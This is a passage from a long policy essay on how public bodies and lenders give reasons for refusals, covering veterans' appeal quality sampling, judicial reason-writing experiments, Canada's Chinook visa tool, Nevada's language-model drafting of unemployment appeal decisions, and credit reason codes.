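A stricter second reading of some of the drafts that reviewers passed would help the office see how many errors they miss. A larger sample would only make the office more certain of the wrong figure. In the imaginary office, reviewers catch 60 of the 400 faulty drafts in a sample of 1,000, so 340 of the 940 drafts they pass are faulty. A second team that reads 100 of the 940 at random, and misses nothing, will find errors in about 36, which is enough to expose the problem. The office could also add some drafts with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

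Changes in the reported rate are hard to interpret for the same reason. Representative Franklin asked Arnold whether the Board's judges were deciding better since it had stopped expecting new judges to have seven years' experience in veterans' law. Arnold believed they were and cited the recent rise in the accuracy rate as evidence. He may be right, but if reviewers in the imaginary office became slightly more lenient and caught 12 percent of errors instead of 15, its reported error rate would fall from 6 percent to 4.8 percent even if its decisions had not improved.

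VA now reports a similar figure for initial claims, which its regional offices decide. According to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, VA said in 2026 that these decisions were 94.02 percent accurate and that automation had improved both speed and accuracy. The second decimal place means little without a measure of how many errors the checkers miss.

### Finding inconsistency

Sampling can reveal problems that no single statement of reasons can, however honest or detailed. Two judges may read the same evidence, reach opposite results and both explain themselves well. In 1997, VA staff looked at about 50 cases in which the Board had awarded benefits that a regional office had refused. They concluded that in most of them the Board had weighed the same evidence differently from the regional office.

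The most direct test of consistency is to give the same file to many decision-makers. GAO recommended this in 2002, suggesting that VA write hypothetical claims about conditions that are hard to judge, send them to adjudicators at every level and compare the results. VA agreed that consistency was important but said that training and communication were the best way to achieve it. The Board's refusal to study consistency came in 2023.

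The Board could learn a good deal by comparing judges' grant rates in decisions it has already issued. It had 134 judges in late 2023 and issued about 103,000 decisions that year, or roughly 770 per judge. It grants at least some relief in about a third of its decisions. Chance would move one judge's annual grant rate by only three or four percentage points either way, so it would not explain the gap between a judge who grants relief in 20 percent of cases and one who grants it in 45 percent. The comparison is fair only if the judges receive similar cases, which random assignment would ensure. Even then, it wouldn't show which judge was right. That partly addresses the Board's worry about independence, because a judge could look at the figures, find good reasons for the difference and change nothing.

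Repeated samples can also show drift, meaning a gradual or sudden change in how an office decides, even when its letters read the same. The Board's monthly sample of 137 cases is too small to detect much drift. A rise in the error rate from 6 to 9 percent could easily be chance, and the Board would need several months of data to be confident that something had changed. Comparing groups of claimants, such as men and women or veterans of different wars, raises the same difficulty as the 24 languages, because each group needs its own large sample.

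### Social Security's use of data

The Social Security Administration (SSA), which decides claims for disability benefits from the general public, has put more effort into finding out why its decisions go wrong. In 1993 it began randomly sampling final decisions by its administrative law judges and re-reading the whole history of each case, including the original refusal. Reviewers asked, for instance, whether the agency could have allowed the claim earlier. SSA used the findings to clarify its instructions and plan training.

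SSA later built "heat maps" that show how often each type of error occurs across all its judges. SSA can speak to a judge who keeps making a mistake, but if most judges make it, the instructions may be unclear. Curda writes that since 2011 the judges have also had a tool that shows why higher reviewers sent back their earlier decisions and links each reason to relevant training. The Board, by contrast, had not analysed the causes of its most common errors when GAO examined it, though it has since consulted SSA about the heat maps.

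SSA also uses software to check drafts outside a sample. One tool flags more than 30 types of possible error for the judge to review before issuing the decision, according to *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice*, an essay in The Regulatory Review by Ho, Marcus and Gerald Ray, a former SSA official. The essay suggests that artificial intelligence could let agencies check every decision continuously. That would remove sampling uncertainty, but errors could still be missed, because software that overlooks a certain kind of mistake will overlook it in every case.

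SSA's approach is better designed to correct errors than the Board's, but the evidence that it works is weaker than the evidence that the Board's review failed. GAO noted in 2002 that nobody had systematically evaluated whether SSA's new instructions and training made its decisions more consistent. Ray led much of the later work himself, and the essay describes what the tools do but not how much they reduced errors. A trial that turned on the drafting tool for a random half of cases would help show whether it reduces errors.

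### The people outside the sample

An office can use a sample to estimate roughly how many people it has wronged, but it can identify only those whose cases were sampled. GAO estimated that at least 1,620 of the Board's decisions under the newer system in fiscal year 2022 contained an error, and the Board's reviewers could identify 144 of them. The other veterans affected received letters that looked the same as everyone else's, and had to rely on the reasons in those letters to discover the error.

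An office can sometimes find these people later. If a sample shows that judges have been misreading a particular regulation, staff can search past decisions for that regulation and reopen the ones the misreading affected. This is much harder when the error is in how a judge weighed one veteran's testimony, because there is nothing to search for and someone would have to reread every file.

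## Experiments on people who write reasons and people who receive them

Every judge at the Board has to write reasons, so the veterans' records can't show how the same judges would decide without that duty, but an experiment can. Researchers give judges case files that are identical except for one fact that should make no legal difference, and randomly choose which judges must write reasons. If that fact changes the decisions, the researchers can check whether writing reasons reduced its influence and whether the judges' reasons mention it. Researchers now use much the same design to test the reasons that language models give.

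### Judges who write before they decide

Liu's (2016) doctoral dissertation, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, describes an experiment with 145 serving judges from the Chinese province of Zhejiang. The judges read about three men who attacked a woman's car, took a handbag containing 80,360 yuan and fled on a motorcycle. The woman chased them in her car and knocked them down, killing one. The judges had to decide whether this was legitimate self-defence, which would mean an acquittal, or excessive self-defence, and then choose a sentence. About half of them also read that the woman was a government official and that the money was a bribe she had solicited that day. The bribe had no bearing on self-defence and would be dealt with in a separate trial.

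Some judges decided directly, with no time limit. Others first had to write down what might justify each of the two verdicts. A third group had to wait for a minute before deciding.

| Procedure | Average sentence, money was a bribe | Average sentence, no mention of a bribe | Time before deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide directly | 2.04 years | 0.74 years | 206 seconds |
| Write reasons first | 0.96 years | 0.62 years | 322 seconds |
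| Wait for a minute first | 0.98 years | 0.65 years | 284 seconds |

The bribe added about 1.3 years to the sentence when judges decided directly, but only about four months when they wrote reasons first. That reduction of 0.96 years is large, but each group had only 20 to 27 judges. The margin of error is about one year either way, so the result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. The verdicts are even less conclusive. Among judges who decided directly, 71 percent convicted the corrupt official and 56 percent convicted the woman with no bribe, a difference that chance could easily produce.

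Waiting shrank the gap in sentences about as much as writing did, so the benefit may come from the extra time rather than the writing. Judges in both groups were also less confident in their decisions than those who decided directly (64 and 66 percent, against 72 percent), which fits Liu's view that they were questioning their first reaction.

Liu also checked whether writing simply makes judges ignore aggravating facts. In another case, a restaurant worker stole from his colleagues, and some judges read that he had a recent conviction for theft, which Chinese law treats as a ground for a longer sentence. The conviction added about a year to the sentence whether or not judges wrote first. Liu concludes that writing reduces only improper influences. But judges in the theft case had to explain only the sentence they were going to give, whereas judges in the self-defence case had to argue for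 both verdicts. Having to argue against their own inclination may be what helped the judges in the self-defence case. An ordinary refusal letter defends a single outcome, so writing one doesn't require that.

Judges' awards also seem to depend on whether they write their reasons before or after deciding. In another of Liu's experiments, judges considered the case of a poor man who hit someone while taking his pregnant wife to hospital by motorcycle. The victim spent 56 days in hospital. The law required the man to pay for the whole loss, though the judges might well have wanted to spare him. All the judges wrote reasons, some before giving a verdict and others afterwards. Those who wrote first awarded the victim about 183,000 yuan on average, compared with 138,000 from those who decided first. If the order had no effect, a difference this large among 74 judges would occur by chance less than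 3 percent of the time.

Liu regards the higher award as the more careful decision because it follows the law, but someone who thinks the law is too harsh on poor defendants might prefer the lower one. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) reports four experiments on such cases, where a formal rule conflicts with what seems fair to the people involved. According to Bar-Ilan University's summary of the research, *Judicial decision making*, having to write reasons moved decisions towards the formal rule. In a benefits office, the same tendency could mean fewer arbitrary refusals but also fewer exceptions for people whose circumstances the rule's drafters never considered.

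### Reasons that omit what mattered

Other experiments with judges show how little written reasons can reveal. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal. They varied whether a weak precedent favoured the defendant and whether he had certain legally irrelevant personal characteristics. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the characteristics. Judges were more likely to convict a defendant who showed no sympathy for his victim. Liu recounts that in the reasons they wrote after reaching a verdict, the judges discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's character.

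Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) found the reverse in China, where judges may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment. Most Chinese judges had said in surveys that precedent played at most a marginal role in their decisions. In the experiment, precedent appeared to influence the judges significantly, and they spent more time reading earlier cases than statutes, but they rarely mentioned the precedent in their reasons. Judges in both countries gave the kind of reason that their legal system accepts, so someone who read only their opinions would overestimate the influence of precedent on the American judges and underestimate it on the Chinese ones.

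Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, studied how judges justify decisions influenced by an improper factor. In one of their cases, a landlord was late in letting a tenant move in, and Chinese judges awarded the tenant more compensation if the file described the landlord as having bad character. The experiments showed that judges may use various legal techniques to rationalise such results. For instance, a judge who dislikes a landlord can take a generous view of the tenant's losses. The opinion then looks like ordinary legal work, and the judge may sincerely believe it.

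The duty to give reasons can therefore reduce a bias or help conceal it, and timing probably explains much of the difference. Writing can still change the outcome if the judge has not yet settled on one, but after deciding, a judge will find it easiest to write a defence of the decision. Even writing first doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. Liu's judges still gave the corrupt official a somewhat longer sentence on average, and a judge influenced by the bribe would have had good reason not to mention it.

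Having someone else write the reasons may be even worse. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias* (Liu 2018), the published version of the self-defence research, adds an experiment modelled on judges who have their law clerks write opinions. Delegation reinforced the judges' biases. This is only indirect evidence about software, but at least one court now works in a similar way. In Shenzhen, judges make an initial decision, a language model generates reasoning to support it, and the judges revise the text, according to *How do judges use large language models* (Liu and Li 2025). Liu and Li expect this pattern to last. It spares judges the writing, which is the part of the process that seemed to help in Liu's experiments.

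### When having to answer to someone improves judgement

Psychologists have studied a broader version of the same question, using "accountability" to mean expecting to have to justify one's judgements to other people. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and found that accountability can reduce bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on the conditions. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

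Timing is one of those conditions, because people who know in advance that they will have to explain themselves tend to consider the evidence more self-critically, whereas people who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments in their own defence. It also matters whether they know their audience's view. If they do, adopting it is easiest, but otherwise they have to anticipate objections from several directions. The review also favoured accountability for process (how someone reached a judgement) over accountability for outcome (whether the judgement turned out well).

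A legal duty to give reasons meets the first condition only in part. Officials know before they open a file that they will have to explain the decision, but the law seldom stops them from deciding first and writing the reasons afterwards. They also tend to know what their readers want. The Board's longer decisions and flat award rate are roughly what we would expect from this research when people know what their audience demands.

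Adding readers may not help much. In one of Liu's experiments, telling some judges that law students at Peking University would discuss their anonymized decisions in class made no detectable difference. Only about 50 judges took part, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The anonymity also meant that no judge would have to answer for a bad decision.

Later research broadly supports the view that accountability makes people more careful, but it complicates the preference for process. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (2019) covers 266 experiments, in which the most common effect was that accountable people took longer to decide. Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, tested professional regulators as well as students. Accountability improved the regulators' recall of the information and kept them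 from giving too much weight to what they had read last.

*The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* found that accountability for process improved judgement in simple tasks, where each piece of information counts separately, but that the advantage did not carry over to tasks where the pieces have to be interpreted together. Many legal files have to be interpreted in this way. The meaning of a gap in a veteran's medical records, for example, may depend on whether he was healthy or had no doctor. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) found that forecasters who had to answer for both their process and their results made more accurate predictions than those who answered for process alone. A duty to give reasons is mostly accountability for process. Few offices ever tell officials whether the claims they refused were refused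 correctly, though they could do so through a good system of quality review.

### How people judge the reasons they receive

Henning and Langenbach (2024) asked how reasons affect the people who read them in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*. Their 4,250 participants matched the German population in age, gender and education. Each participant read three letters, each refusing a different imaginary applicant: an asylum seeker who wanted to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place close to home, and a graduate who applied for a master's course in psychology. Some participants saw letters signed by an official, and others saw letters stating that the decision was fully automated.

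The letters gave either no reason or one of four kinds. The least informative was only that the decision followed the applicable regulations. The second was the general rule, such as that places depend on the capacity of the chosen daycare centres. The other two added something about the individual case to that rule. The causal reason was that the centres the mother had chosen were full, and the counterfactual reason was that she might have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

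Participants rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table shows how many points each kind of reason added, compared with a letter without reasons.

| Reason in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" only | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
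| General rule and counterfactual reason | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| General rule and causal reason | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Without reasons, participants rated automated decisions almost 0.6 points lower than human ones. With a reason about the individual case, the difference fell to about 0.2 points. German administrative law exempts certain automated decisions from the duty to give reasons, even though reasons made the most difference to how people saw such decisions in this experiment.

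An effect of about one point on a seven-point scale is substantial for a sentence or two of text. The effect might be smaller among people who had actually lost a daycare place, because the participants had nothing at stake. Henning and Langenbach also kept the grounds for refusal simple, and they leave open whether the result would hold for decisions that involve more discretion.

The reference to "applicable regulations" is boilerplate. The applicant learns nothing from it, since every lawful decision follows the applicable regulations, but it still made the refusals seem fairer. When a person decided on university admissions, refusals with this reference seemed about as fair as those with reasons about the individual case, and fairer than those with the general rule, which was unusually long in that letter.

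Ratings didn't closely follow usefulness either. In the daycare case, participants thought it fairer to tell the mother that her chosen centres were full than to tell her that she might have got a place at a centre further away. Only the counterfactual reason points to something she could do next, although it may also have made the refusal sound like her fault.

More importantly, the ratings could not depend on whether the reasons were faithful, because the applicants were imaginary and no office had decided anything. Participants could judge only the wording. If a real office turned the mother down because of her foreign surname but wrote that the centres were full, its letter would be identical to the honest one, and she would have no grounds for rating it lower unless she found out the truth. People can therefore accept a reason that is not faithful, and an office that judged its letters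 by satisfaction surveys or the number of complaints might not notice if plausible reasons replaced true ones.

Human oversight can have a similar effect. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. When a person reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, participants overall considered the procedure as fair as a purely human one, even when the review was minimal. The effect was only partial among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed automated process look legitimate.

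## Canadian visa refusals and Nevada unemployment appeals: software that drafts the reasons

Liu's experiments suggest that writing reasons helps most, if it helps at all, when the decision-maker writes them herself before reaching an outcome. Some public offices now use software to write part or all of the text. Canada's immigration department gives visa officers ready-made refusal wording through a spreadsheet tool, and Nevada's employment agency has bought a language model that drafts whole decisions on unemployment appeals. In both places, an official signs the decision and takes responsibility for the reasons.

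### How Chinook works

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), which decides visa applications, keeps its files in a database called the Global Case Management System. Officers have to load several screens to read one application, which is slow where the internet connection is poor. In March 2018 the department began using Chinook, a tool its staff had built in Microsoft Excel. According to IRCC's *Processing aids*, Chinook puts the key information on one screen, uses no artificial intelligence and doesn't recommend decisions. According to an affidavit the department filed in court, summarised by the immigration lawyer Meurrens in *Chinook*, an officer sees many applications at once on a single spreadsheet and can complete administrative steps for them in batches.

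In *Mehrara v. Canada*, the Federal Court (2024) described the next steps. Officers read applicants' details, such as age and marital status, in columns, and can open the application documents at the same time. Another part of the tool then offers pre-written reasons for refusal, which the officer can adapt to the applicant. Chinook sends the decision and the final reasons back to the database, which stores them. Every day, the department deletes everything else that Chinook generates, including the spreadsheets and the officers' working notes, which a user manual compares to post-its.

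The department says that Chinook lets some offices process up to 35 percent more applications. IRCC's *CIMM* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, reports an efficiency gain of 18 to 30 percent. Neither figure shows whether officers refuse more people than they would without the tool. To find out, the department would have to compare refusal rates for similar applications processed with and without Chinook.

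### Reasons that have to add up

In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada set out how judges should review most decisions by officials. A judge normally asks whether a decision is reasonable, which is an easier test to meet than whether it is correct. The official's reasoning must be coherent and justify the outcome in light of the evidence and the law. The person challenging the decision must show a serious flaw in it, and judges don't reweigh the evidence except in unusual circumstances. They start from the reasons the official gave, so a refusal with poor reasons can be overturned even if a better-written refusal of the same application would have been upheld.

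Applicants learned about Chinook from court papers, according to The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns*. The department then sought a judge's approval for the tool in *Ocran v. Canada* (2022), which *Canada Study Permit Litigation* (Christian, 2022) calls a test case. The court dismissed the student's challenge on other grounds without approving the tool, and left open whether the department should have kept the Chinook spreadsheets, according to Prehar's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*.

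Christian thinks lawyers paid so much attention to Chinook that they missed the ruling on money in *Ocran*. Under the department's published guidelines, students had to show enough funds for their first year and a probable source for later years. Justice Little instead expected Ocran to show funds for the full cost of her two-year course, 58,000 Canadian dollars. In *Ibekwe* (2022), another judge followed him and upheld the refusal of a Nigerian student who had about $76,000 for a four-year course that cost about $34,100 a year. The officer had written that he was not satisfied that sufficient funds were available. He could have written this whether he wanted one year's costs or all four, so the student couldn't tell how much he would need for a new application. Earlier judges of the same court had accepted one year's funds.

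*Haghshenas v. Canada* was a more direct challenge to the software. Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian, applied for a permit to start a business in Canada installing and servicing lifts and escalators. In the refusal letter, the officer wrote that, given the purpose of his visit, they were not convinced he would leave at the end of his stay. The officer's notes, which did not come with the letter, were much more specific. Haghshenas had forecast a first-year profit of more than $540,000 without evidence of a single client, and he had budgeted for an office but no warehouse.

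The Federal Court (2023) upheld the refusal. Haghshenas had argued that an artificial intelligence tool, Chinook, helped produce it. Justice Brown accepted that description of the tool, which the department disputes, but held that it made no difference because an officer had made the decision and the court had to decide whether that decision was reasonable. He also held that the department need not send the notes with the letter, because applicants can ask for them.

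The officer's notes are fairly detailed and give good grounds for doubting that the business would benefit Canada, but they don't obviously explain why its owner would overstay. Haghshenas pointed out that his wife and children were remaining in Iran and that he had returned home from earlier trips abroad. The notes mention neither fact. The judge declined to weigh the evidence again, presuming that the officer had considered all of it.

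Fatemah Mehrara, also from Iran, won her case in October 2024. She wanted to take a master's degree in management and bring her son, while her husband stayed behind. In her study plan, she explained that the pandemic had halted her production business and that she needed management skills to build a new one. The officer wrote that it was unclear why she would study when she had a business to maintain, and that her ties to Iran were weaker because close family would travel with her. Justice Battista found that neither reason made sense on the evidence. The officer hadn't dealt with the study plan, or explained why leaving her husband at home gave her so little reason to return.

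He also quoted an earlier ruling that refusing a student because her child is coming too amounts to refusing everyone who travels with a relative. This illustrates Schauer's point about generality. The officer's reason applied to a class of applicants whom the department doesn't refuse, so it couldn't be an adequate reason for refusing Mehrara. The judge sent her application to a different officer, who could still refuse it with better reasons, much as the Board can after a remand in a veteran's case.

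The notes on Haghshenas and Mehrara have the same two-sentence conclusion, even though one applicant wanted to install lifts and the other to study. Both have a misplaced full stop after "Weighing the factors in this application", so the sentences almost certainly came from a common template. The shared wording didn't decide either case, because the judges looked at how well the rest of each note dealt with the applicant's evidence.

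Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, find the same approach in other rulings. In *Raja* (2023), the applicant's objection to Chinook failed because he had no evidence that it had made the officer overlook anything. In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes were mostly boilerplate, apparently from Chinook, and Justice Grammond set the refusal aside because the reasoning was illogical. He accepted that standard wording can be proper if the court can still see that the officer thought about the facts. The same judge set aside the refusal in *Khosravi* (2023), where the officer had not responded to a detailed study plan, but he did not find that Chinook caused the error. The latest ruling in the survey, which was published in July 2026, is *Mehrara*.

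### Notes that now come with the refusal

In July 2025, CIC News' *Refused applicants will now get more transparency from IRCC* reported that Canada's immigration department was starting to give refused applicants the officer's decision notes without being asked. Applicants still have to file an access to information request for the complete case notes, which also record how the department processed the application.

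This is a real improvement for someone like Haghshenas. He couldn't fix a general doubt about the purpose of his visit, but he could have learned from the notes that he needed to find clients and budget for a warehouse. The notes help much less when they are boilerplate too. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who gave evidence about Chinook in *Mehrara*, told The PIE News that the early examples contained "merely the same boilerplate language". They also left out whether the officer had used Chinook, how the department had triaged the application and when each step took place. If lawyers had those times for enough files, they could show, for example, that an officer had finished forty refusals in ten minutes.

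Better notes could reduce court challenges by persuading some applicants that the refusal was justified, or increase them by showing others what to attack. A commentator quoted by The PIE News expected superficial or templated notes to make little difference. Nobody seems to have published figures that would settle the question. The number of challenges would also be a poor measure of the quality of reasons, because many applicants can't afford to go to court, as immigration practitioners argue in *Unreasonable Immigration Refusals on the Rise in Canada* (2025).

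### Nevada's plan for drafted decisions

In Nevada, the software writes much more of the decision. Someone refused unemployment benefits can appeal to a referee, a state employee who holds a hearing and then issues a written decision. By summer 2024 the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation had more than 10,000 appeals outstanding. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the department's chief information officer said it couldn't simply add staff, because referees need specialised knowledge of state and federal law. In August 2024 state officials approved a contract with Google for a language model to help with the appeals.

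After a hearing, the model reads the transcript and the evidence, checks Nevada law and drafts a ruling that approves, denies or modifies the claim. According to a press account quoted by the legal scholar Pasquale (2025) in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, a referee then signs the draft if they agree with it, or revises it if they disagree, in which case the department investigates the discrepancy.

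Officials first said the tool could cut the time needed to write a decision from several hours to five minutes in some cases, as Gizmodo's *Google's AI will help decide whether unemployed workers get benefits* reported. That estimate didn't include the referee's review. In March 2026 the department gave fuller estimates in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. A case takes between 10 minutes and several hours without the tool. With it, the model takes five minutes and the review adds 10 to 30. A three-hour case would therefore take 15 to 35 minutes, but a ten-minute case would take longer than it does now.

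The department promised that a person would review every draft and that two state workers would take part in each case. Google may not use the appeals to train its model for other purposes, according to Fortune (2024), and the data must stay in the continental United States. The tool can handle appeals without the claimants' consent.

The contract also requires that state workers judge the model's decisions correct nine times out of ten. If the model only just met that standard, 10,000 appeals would produce 1,000 wrong drafts, and referees who caught four out of five would still sign 200 of them. The department hasn't said how many mistakes referees make on their own. The standard also measures only outcomes, so a draft could count as correct even if its reasons were wrong. In testing, the model sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to use all the documents in the file. Christopher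 Sewell, the department's director, said staff had fixed both problems, but teaching the model to rule accurately was taking "a lot longer than we thought".

*Transforming Public Service* (2025), the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's entry for a 2025 technology award, claimed that the tool had cut decision times by up to 75 percent and made decisions more consistent. Yet in March 2026 the department was still testing the tool on old appeals and expected to begin using it in the coming weeks. The earlier results must have come from tests, or from limited use that officials did not mention in 2026.

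Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, has since written that the department has rolled out the tool. In *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion article in The Nevada Independent, he predicts that referees will defer to the drafts. People tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when they have contrary evidence, and a referee who keeps rejecting drafts will slow down an office that bought the tool for speed. The planned investigations could add to that pressure, because a referee triggers one only by disagreeing with the model. Driscoll has no data on what Nevada's referees do, and the department has apparently published no results from live appeals.

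### Whether an official can delegate the thinking

Even if the drafts were very accurate, Pasquale would still object to a referee who signs them without much thought, because he believes that whoever has the authority to decide a case has a duty to think about it. His main legal support is *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a proposed development on land that a group of First Nations women regarded as sacred. The law required a government minister to consider the representations people had sent him, but he relied on a summary. The judges held that he could get help finding out what the documents contained but had to understand and evaluate them himself. Justice Kiefel wrote that a minister who reads only a summary considers "someone else's view" of the representations.

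Drafting software can be compared to the clerks who have always drafted for judges. Pasquale rejects the comparison partly because a clerk has experience of the world, while a language model merely predicts the next word. This is the weaker part of his case, because people disagree about how much a model that predicts words can understand. The argument from delegation doesn't depend on what the model is, since the minister in *Tickner* would have been just as wrong to rely on an excellent summary by a person.

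Pasquale doesn't demand a thoughtful human for every decision. He thinks a camera and a computer can issue a ticket for running a red light, and he accepts that a minister can't be expected to read all 700 pages of submissions, though the official must consider the arguments that could decide the case.

By that standard, a Nevada referee starts in a better position than the minister did, because she has heard the witnesses herself. She would still fail in her duty if she let the model decide which of them to believe. A visa officer who uses Chinook may never meet the applicant. He does what *Tickner* requires if he reads, understands and weighs the study plan himself, but if he reads only the spreadsheet columns, his position is much closer to the minister's.

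The best reply to Pasquale is that overworked officials were signing other people's words long before language models existed. He cites the legal scholar Adam Samaha, who argues that rubber-stamping is sometimes justified, for instance when it produces good enough decisions without using too many resources. Chinook's standard refusals don't require artificial intelligence. If a claimant would otherwise wait several months for a templated decision, she may well be better off with one drafted by a language model.

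Readers can often recognise a template, and that reply overlooks this practical advantage, though it is persuasive about how much officials think. The applicants in *Khosravi* and *Mehrara* succeeded because the officers' reasons did not deal with the detailed study plans in the files. A language model given Mehrara's study plan would probably have mentioned the pandemic and her closed business, then offered a plausible ground for doubting that she would return. The judge would have had much less reason to intervene, even if the officer had given her case no more thought before signing the refusal.

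### What a court can detect

A court can compare the reasons with the file and see whether an official ignored important evidence, contradicted herself or applied the wrong law, and whether the reasons contain fabrications. Pasquale mentions orders from two US federal judges, whose staff had used generative AI, that misquoted state law and attributed made-up quotations to defendants. These errors are serious, but anyone with the documents can find them.

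Courts find it much harder to tell whether the official read the file. Mehrara's lawyers tried to show this by estimating how long the officer had spent on her application. Justice Battista called their concerns speculative because the estimate rested on untested assumptions that the department disputed. He refused to drop the presumption that officers consider all the evidence, even for applications processed in Chinook. He also saw no need for the working notes, because an officer's passing thoughts have little or no bearing on whether the final reasons are adequate. The judges in *Tickner* took nearly the opposite view and cared about what had gone on in the minister's mind. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a legal commentary, concludes from *Mehrara* that people are entitled to know "not much at all" about the technology behind a decision.

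A hidden influence on the decision is just as hard to prove. The department has a separate tool that scans applications for patterns associated with past fraud or other problems, and some of the risk indicators it produces can appear in Chinook. An officer who saw one might become suspicious and then refuse the application for weak family ties. Her reasons could be coherent without mentioning the indicator that prompted the refusal. Mehrara's file contained no risk indicator, so the court did not have to address this problem. But Justice Battista cautioned that deleting all of Chinook's material every day "may not reflect best practice", particularly where risk indicators are present.

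A Nevada claimant could have even more difficulty. British and Australian courts can overturn a decision if an official relied on technology so heavily that she didn't use her own judgement, but Pasquale notes that the United States has no such doctrine. He also quotes a warning that a Nevada district court can't substitute its own judgement for the referee's. If the model's account of the testimony is wrong but plausible, and the referee signs it, the mistake may be very hard to undo.

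The department can find out more easily than a court whether its referees are thinking. Samaha has considered "thoughtfulness audits" but doubts that anyone could define rubber-stamping precisely or verify it cheaply. In Nevada, the department could instead compare how often drafts reach the wrong result with how often referees change the result. If one draft in ten is wrong and referees change the result in only one in fifty, then at least 8 percent of the final decisions are wrong, whatever the referees were thinking. The department could also plant errors in some drafts, as an office can do to test its quality reviewers, and correct them before the decisions go out. It would have to keep the original drafts to do either.

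## Credit refusals: computed reason codes and the right to have a score explained

A lender that uses a points-based score can calculate its reason for refusing a loan from the numbers that produced the refusal, whereas Nevada's model drafts its reasons separately. American lenders have had to give applicants reasons since the 1970s, and computers have supplied many of those reasons for decades. Credit therefore has the longest record of automated reasons.

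### What an American lender has to tell the applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US federal law against discrimination in lending, requires a lender that refuses credit to give its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must state its principal reasons specifically. BankersOnline's *Reg B Adverse Action* quotes the rule that a lender can't simply cite its "internal standards or policies" or tell an applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

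The official *Comment for 1002.9* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator responsible, sets no fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. Each reason must be a factor that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If a lender refuses an applicant a loan because of her car's age, the notice must say so, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a debt.

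These rules help applicants learn the reasons for a refusal more than they help them get a different result. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without saying that hers was too short or how long would have been enough.

The reason must also come from the stage at which the applicant failed. If she passes the automatic score but a loan officer turns her down after reading her file, the lender must give the officer's reasons and can't cite the weakest items in her score instead.

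A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies when a lender relies on outside information, such as a credit report. The lender must disclose that it did so and, if it used a credit score, supply the score and usually up to four factors that lowered it. Those factors explain the score, which may be only part of the lender's decision, so they don't replace the reasons for the refusal. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is meant to make lending decisions more transparent and guard against discrimination, while the FCRA is meant to alert people to negative information about them and gives them 60 days to ask for the details.

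### How a scorecard produces a reason code

Suppose a lender uses a scorecard, the points-based kind of scoring model, with a pass mark of 200, and an applicant gets 180. To choose its reasons, the lender can compare her points on each factor with an average. The CFPB accepts averages for either of two groups: applicants whose totals were at or slightly above the pass mark, or all applicants. With invented figures, the two comparisons might look like this:

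| Factor | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 45 | 50 | 5 | 68 | 23 |
| Share of card limits in use | 30 | 48 | 18 | 50 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 38 | 13 | 40 | 15 |
| Recent applications for credit | 40 | 34 | none | 36 | none |
| Time at current address | 40 | 32 | none | 34 | none |
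| Total | 180 | 202 | | 228 | |

Compared with people who only just passed, she loses most on card use, followed by the length of her credit history. Compared with all applicants, she loses most on missed payments, followed by card use. A notice listing two reasons would therefore mention missed payments only if the lender compared her with all applicants. People who only just pass have often missed payments too, so her record hardly sets her apart from them. This lender could avoid the problem by listing all three shortfalls, but a lender with twenty factors and room for four reasons could not.

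Both lists are accurate, and anyone who has the scorecard and the averages can check the arithmetic. They are less useful as advice. Suppose she would gain 22 points by paying her cards down from 85 percent of their limits to below 50 percent. That alone would bring her to 202 points and get her the loan, but she couldn't learn that from either list. Missed payments come first on the second list, and she can't undo those.

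### When a model responds to combinations

In a scorecard, the points lost on one factor don't depend on the others, but in a neural network or a model that combines hundreds of decision trees, the effect of one factor can depend on the rest. Lenders that use these models need an attribution method, which divides the difference between two scores among the inputs. More than one way of dividing it is defensible.

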